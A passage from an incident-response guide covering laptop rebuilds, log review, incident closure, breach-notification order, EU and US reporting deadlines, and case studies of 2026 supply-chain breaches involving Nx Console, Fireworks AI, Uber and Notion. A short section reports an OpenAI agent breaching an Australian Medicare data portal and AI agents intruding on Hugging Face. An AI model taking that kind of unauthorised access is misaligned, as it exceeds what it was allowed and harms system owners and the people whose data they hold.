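The search also has to cover every repository the stolen account could change. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Use 4,837 Stolen GitHub Accounts to Target 61,764 Repositories*, describes a November campaign that reached an average of 13 repositories per account. Many owners are slow to check their repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reports that six days after a public list named 123 infected repositories, 86 were still serving the stealer and owners had cleaned only 21.

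### When to rebuild the laptop

The organisation should rebuild any laptop on which malicious code ran, even if a search finds nothing more. Rebuilding takes about half a day, usually less time than a thorough search.

A rebuild is unnecessary if the records show that the malicious version arrived but never ran, for instance because the allowlist had disabled it. It is also unnecessary when an agent misused a credential without any malware, but the team should still check what the agent changed, including its own settings.

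Rebuilding a computer can bring the attacker back if the team restores too much. The team should reinstall the operating system from the manufacturer's source and copy back documents, but leave behind hidden settings folders, where agents' hooks are stored. VS Code can also synchronise a user's extensions between computers, so the developer should switch that off until somebody has checked the list. The team should restore projects from repositories that have passed the search for malicious files. It should rebuild any remote machine or container that ran the agent in the same way.

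The developer's new credentials should go straight to the rebuilt laptop and never onto the old installation.

### Which logs to read

The logs show whether a thief used the stolen credentials, which decides how much the team has to undo.

| Service | Signs of use by a thief |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Copying of many repositories, new keys, changed workflow files, deleted records of job runs |
| Cloud account | Sessions from unfamiliar addresses, new users or keys, reads from the store of secrets |
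| Package registry | A version with no matching release in the company's own repository |
| Kubernetes | Reads of application secrets, new accounts |
| Database | Logins from an unfamiliar machine, unusually large queries |
| Chat and password manager | Exports, and sessions on new devices |
| AI model account | Requests at odd hours or to models the company doesn't use |

The log search should start well before the first known theft. Infinum planned to review its cloud logs from 29 April, 12 days before the malicious TanStack release. The search should continue past the last revocation, because attacker activity after that point can reveal a credential the team missed.

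A change in the program using a token can be a clue, as can a change in the address it is used from. When the attacker returned to Nx's repositories on 15 May, requests with the same token came from a Python program instead of a JavaScript one. The bulk deletions of job records were an even clearer sign, but nobody read those entries in Nx's log for a week.

Some logs are deleted quickly, and others were never kept. GitHub logs code copying only on its enterprise plan, and keeps those logs for seven days. AWS doesn't record reads of stored files unless the customer has switched that on. On the first day, the team should export whatever logs exist. Where there is no log, it should assume that the thief used the credential.

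### When the incident can close

The person in charge should close the incident only when all of these are true:

1. The team can explain how the attacker got in and when, and has closed that route.
2. Every credential on the list of exposed ones has a recorded time of revocation, and the old value fails when somebody tries it.
3. Every action that the logs show under those credentials has an explanation, and the team has reversed any harmful change.
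4. Somebody has searched each place in the persistence table, including every branch of every repository the stolen accounts could change.
5. The organisation has rebuilt every machine on which the malware ran.
6. Alerts on the affected accounts work, and a named person will read them for the next 90 days.

The 90 days allow for thieves who wait before using stolen credentials, as the Red Hat attackers did. Florescu's token was about 19 weeks old when the attacker used it, but nobody knows when it was stolen.

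Someone who took no part in the clean-up should check the list. Grafana Labs finished its own investigation on 27 May and then brought in Mandiant, which completed an independent one on 18 June. Grafana Labs also kept each repository frozen until engineers had reviewed it in full and moved it to short-lived credentials from a broker. A small company can ask a colleague from another team to pick ten revoked credentials at random and try them. If any still work, the team should recheck the whole list.

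If a team can't establish how the attacker got in, it should treat everything the affected person's accounts could reach as exposed, replace all of it, and record the cause as unknown. A successful login with any credential on the list reopens the incident.

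## Notifying others, and acting on a supplier's notice

Stolen credentials can harm people outside the organisation while the team is still investigating, so the team should start notifying others on the first day.

### Whom to tell, and in what order

Those who can stop the harm fastest should hear first. For a theft through an extension, a sensible order is:

1. The issuers of any credentials that the team can't revoke itself, within the first hour. They may also have records that the customer lacks, as GitHub's support staff did for Florescu.
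2. The extension's author and every marketplace that carries it, also within the first hour, because other people are still installing it. The message should give the exact version, its checksum and the time it ran.
3. Partners whose data or systems the credentials opened, on the same day, so that they can search their own logs. METR (2026) alerted the AI company whose credits the thief had been spending and kept it informed.
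4. The insurer, before the organisation hires outside help, since many policies pay only for firms that the insurer has approved.
5. The police, within a day or two.
6. Regulators, within the legal deadlines below.
7. Customers, as soon as they can do something to protect themselves.

Customers become the first to notify when the organisation is itself spreading the harm, as Nx was on 18 May. An early call to the company that hosts the thief's server is also worthwhile. Rojas reports that Cursor got the server behind the tampered Claude Code extension taken down this way.

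### The main legal deadlines

Four rules matter most to a company that does business in the EU or lists its shares in the US.

| Rule | Who has to report | What starts the clock | First deadline | Later deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU), Articles 33 and 34 | Organisations that decide how people's data is used | Becoming aware of a breach of personal data | 72 hours, to the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | The people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
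| NIS2 Directive (EU), Article 23 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as health, energy and cloud services | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours, for an early warning | 72 hours for a fuller notification; a final report one month after that |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US Securities and Exchange Commission) | Companies listed in the US | Deciding that the incident is material, meaning that it would matter to investors | Four business days | An amendment when missing facts become known |
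| Cyber Resilience Act (EU), Article 14 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Becoming aware of a flaw that attackers are exploiting, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours, for an early warning | 72 hours for a fuller notification; a final report 14 days after a fix exists for a flaw, or one month after the notification for an incident |

The duty on product makers has applied only since 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale. Its definition of a severe incident includes one that could lead to malicious code running on users' systems, so a poisoned release of a commercial extension would almost certainly count. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches to 96 hours, so a lawyer should confirm the current text. US states have their own laws on telling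 residents about stolen data.

#### Which clocks apply to the sample laptop

Suppose the alert arrives at 10:00 on a Monday, and at 14:00 the cloud logs show that the thief used the permanent cloud key to copy customer records.

The time limit for the data protection report starts at about 14:00, because the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that somebody has compromised personal data. The report is due by 14:00 on Thursday, and a weekend would not extend the deadline. If complete logs showed that nobody had accessed the records, the company would probably only need to keep an internal note. Without logs, it would be safer to report on time and correct the details later, which the regulation allows.

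NIS2 applies only if the company is large enough and in a listed sector. A company that sells its invoicing software as an online service could count as a cloud provider, in which case its early warning would be due by 14:00 on Tuesday.

Any duty to report under the Cyber Resilience Act depends on what happened to the package-publishing token. A malicious release of a product that the company sells in the EU would start the 24-hour reporting deadline. If the token was stolen but nothing was released, the duty is less clear, because the thief could have published a release. A lawyer should answer that question on the first day.

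The US rule matters only if the company is listed there, and the filing deadline runs from the day managers decide that the theft is material. If they decide on Wednesday, the filing is due the following Tuesday. The rule requires them to decide without unreasonable delay, so they can't put off the decision to gain time.

Each clock depends on when the organisation learned a particular fact, so one person should write down those times as the response happens.

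### How METR, GitHub and Cursor told the public

| | METR | GitHub | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public statement | About five months after the theft | One day after detecting the intrusion | The day of the attack |
| Cause | Explained fully in that statement | Extension named two days after detection | Explained 15 days later |
| Help for people affected | Little needed, since the thief took one key | Vague at first, then exact instructions after eight days | Exact hours at once, but one of two bad versions missing |

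Cursor's first notice was the most useful to people who had to act. According to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, the notice gave the hours when the extension was available, the information it tried to collect and the remote access it tried to set up, so users could quickly work out whether they were exposed. The missing version shows why a notice needs a visible list of changes. Vercel (2026), a web-hosting company breached in April, kept a dated log of updates in its bulletin, with separate headings for who was affected and what to do.

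GitHub warned others quickly but didn't at first name the extension behind its breach. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious ‘Nx Console’ VS Code Extension* dates GitHub's first warning, which blamed a "poisoned" VS Code extension, to 19 May. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) reported criticism that other companies couldn't block the extension without its name. GitHub confirmed on 20 May that it was Nx Console, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026). Blocking it would have achieved little by then, because both marketplaces had removed the bad version, but companies that had missed Nx's own warning lost time they could have spent searching their laptops for it.

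GitHub's later notice to customers who run its self-hosted product was much better. *調査報告：GitHub Enterprise Serverサイニングキーローテーション* (Wales, 2026, Japanese version) gave them a script for replacing the key, a checksum to verify the script, and the error message they would see if they skipped the step. It also told cloud customers that they didn't need to do anything.

METR gave the fullest explanation, including why its own staff had missed the theft. Its five-month delay did less harm than might be expected, because the AI company was told directly and nobody else had a secret to replace. Other organisations would still have benefited from knowing sooner that attackers were searching lists of new websites for exposed agent dashboards.

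#### When an organisation's agent breaks into someone else's system

Late notice does more harm when the victim doesn't know anything has happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

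The organisation that runs the agent has the transcript, which may be the best evidence of what the agent did. It should contact the owner of the affected system before anyone else, within a day, and hand over the times, the network addresses and the commands the agent ran. The owner can't fix the weakness or meet its own legal deadlines until it knows about the incident. Organisations should not wait for an investigation to finish before giving notice. In July, Hugging Face itself detected an intrusion by AI agents and published a notice the same week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the company was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data.

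### The October 2026 platform breaches

An organisation can also lose credentials when a supplier that holds copies of them is breached, even if its own laptops are not at fault. Read and McCarthy counted nine AI developer platforms, which help customers build or run AI software, that disclosed breaches in October 2026: Fireworks AI, Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. Three more reports followed within days, and *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) added the login provider WorkOS.

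The attackers broke in by different routes. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning blamed stolen credentials, Railway suspected a flaw in its build system, and Warp pointed to one of its suppliers. They had similar targets, though, and searched for environment variables that customers had stored on the platforms, above all keys to AI models. Northflank told customers to treat every environment variable they had stored with it as compromised. One person reported losing about $371,000 in cryptocurrency through keys kept in Railway. Zeabur is closing down because of its breach.

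### How the Fireworks AI breach reached Uber and Notion

Fireworks discovered on 6 October that somebody was using its internal credentials. It first reported that the intruder had reached secrets customers had stored for evaluation jobs, and that it had no evidence of access to datasets or personal information. A month later it said the intruder had also reached billing information and, for some accounts, datasets and unfinished models, as TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* describes. Meanwhile, on 24 October, an intruder got into its development machines through a company that hosted them.

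Uber had set up a cloud storage area for Fireworks to work in. On 7 October the thief used the supplier's login to copy images of driving licences, along with names, addresses and dates of birth. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports that Uber had alerts switched on, but none fired because the login was valid and the data moved through connections that the break-in at the supplier had opened. The login gave access only to that storage area, which limited the damage, but Inc. Russia reports that nearly 150,000 drivers were notified.

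Fireworks informed Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the data connections the same day. Uber filed notices with state authorities on 10 November, 32 days later.

Notion, a workplace app for notes and documents, used Fireworks to classify customers' conversations with its AI assistant. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | What happened |
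|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks reported access to a small set of data, which at first appeared to be invented test data |
| 3 November | Notion disconnected Fireworks and deleted its data there |
| 6 November | Fireworks warned that the data might include customers' |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirmed that it included conversations with the assistant |
| 9 November | Notion contacted the affected customers |
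| 11 November | Notion revoked the Notion keys it had found in the conversations |

Notion rightly disconnected from Fireworks before it knew that customers' data was involved. But according to Thomas, in *Notion AI : des conversations exposées après le piratage d’un prestataire*, it warned the issuers of other companies' keys only on 12 November. Notion should have warned them as soon as it found the keys, because they could have cancelled the keys for everyone. Notion's contract barred Fireworks from keeping its data, and Notion has not explained why the conversations were there.

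Cursor's loss also began with Fireworks, through the key that eventually led to the tampered Claude Code extension. However, *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three companies' losses.

### What to do on the day a notice arrives

An organisation that receives a supplier's notice should act on the widest plausible reading of it, because Fireworks' first account of the damage was too narrow and Notion's first information was wrong.

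1. Open the supplier's own website to check that the notice is genuine, instead of following a link in an email. After a theft at its analytics supplier Mixpanel in November 2025, OpenAI warned users to expect convincing fake messages, as Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* reports.
2. Write down the time, since the data protection clock may start when the supplier's message arrives.
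3. List every secret stored with the supplier, every key or login issued to it, and the data it could read.
4. Revoke those keys at the services that issued them, starting with the most dangerous. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* stresses that deleting a key from a record leaves it working.
5. Cut the supplier's connections to the organisation's data.
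6. Read the logs for those keys from at least two weeks before the supplier's earliest date. Uber's case shows that a lack of alerts proves little.
7. Search any text the supplier held, such as conversations or support tickets, for secrets that staff or customers had pasted in.
8. Tell the organisation's own customers where they stand. WSO2, a software company, published a one-page statement two days after GitHub's announcement, with plain answers on whether it was affected and whether customers had to act (WSO2's *Unauthorized access to GitHub’s internal repositories* (2026)).
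9. Check the supplier's notice again every day until it closes the incident.

New keys should stay off the platform until the supplier can explain how the attacker got in. SecurityWeek reports that Braintrust, another AI platform, asked customers to replace their stored keys and check the timestamps to confirm the change. The timestamps are a good check that the keys were replaced, but they don't show that the platform is safe again. Fireworks' second break-in came 18 days after it discovered the first, so customers who had quickly stored new keys there might have had to replace their keys twice.

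### What to settle in advance

The easiest way to prepare for a supplier's breach is to share fewer keys and less data. Each supplier should have its own key, so that revoking it affects nobody else, and the key should give access only to what that supplier needs. Where possible, credentials should be short-lived, as Trend Micro (2026) recommends after the Vercel breach. The intruders in that breach could read environment variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive, so organisations should check whether their platforms offer such a setting and use it for every secret. They should also delete old data from shared storage themselves rather than rely on a contract, since Notion's contract did not keep its conversations off Fireworks' systems.

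David also recommends restricting every supplier's key to known network addresses. This may not have helped Uber, because the supplier's own systems were part of the route. The sample laptop's production database password, which works only from the company's network, has the same weakness. If a hosting platform runs the invoicing software, the platform's servers must be allowed to connect to the database, so a thief inside the platform could use the password.

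Contracts should require the supplier to report a suspected breach within 24 hours, to an address that somebody reads at night. Otherwise the wait can be long. Mixpanel discovered a theft of data from its systems on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November.

The organisation should practise cutting off a supplier twice a year. One person disables the supplier's keys and connections while another times it and notes what stops working. A reasonable target is one hour, with the deputy doing the work. The exercise should include switching to a replacement, because losing a supplier can mean losing a product feature. Notion had to turn off the feature that relied on Fireworks, while Cursor moved its AI traffic elsewhere.
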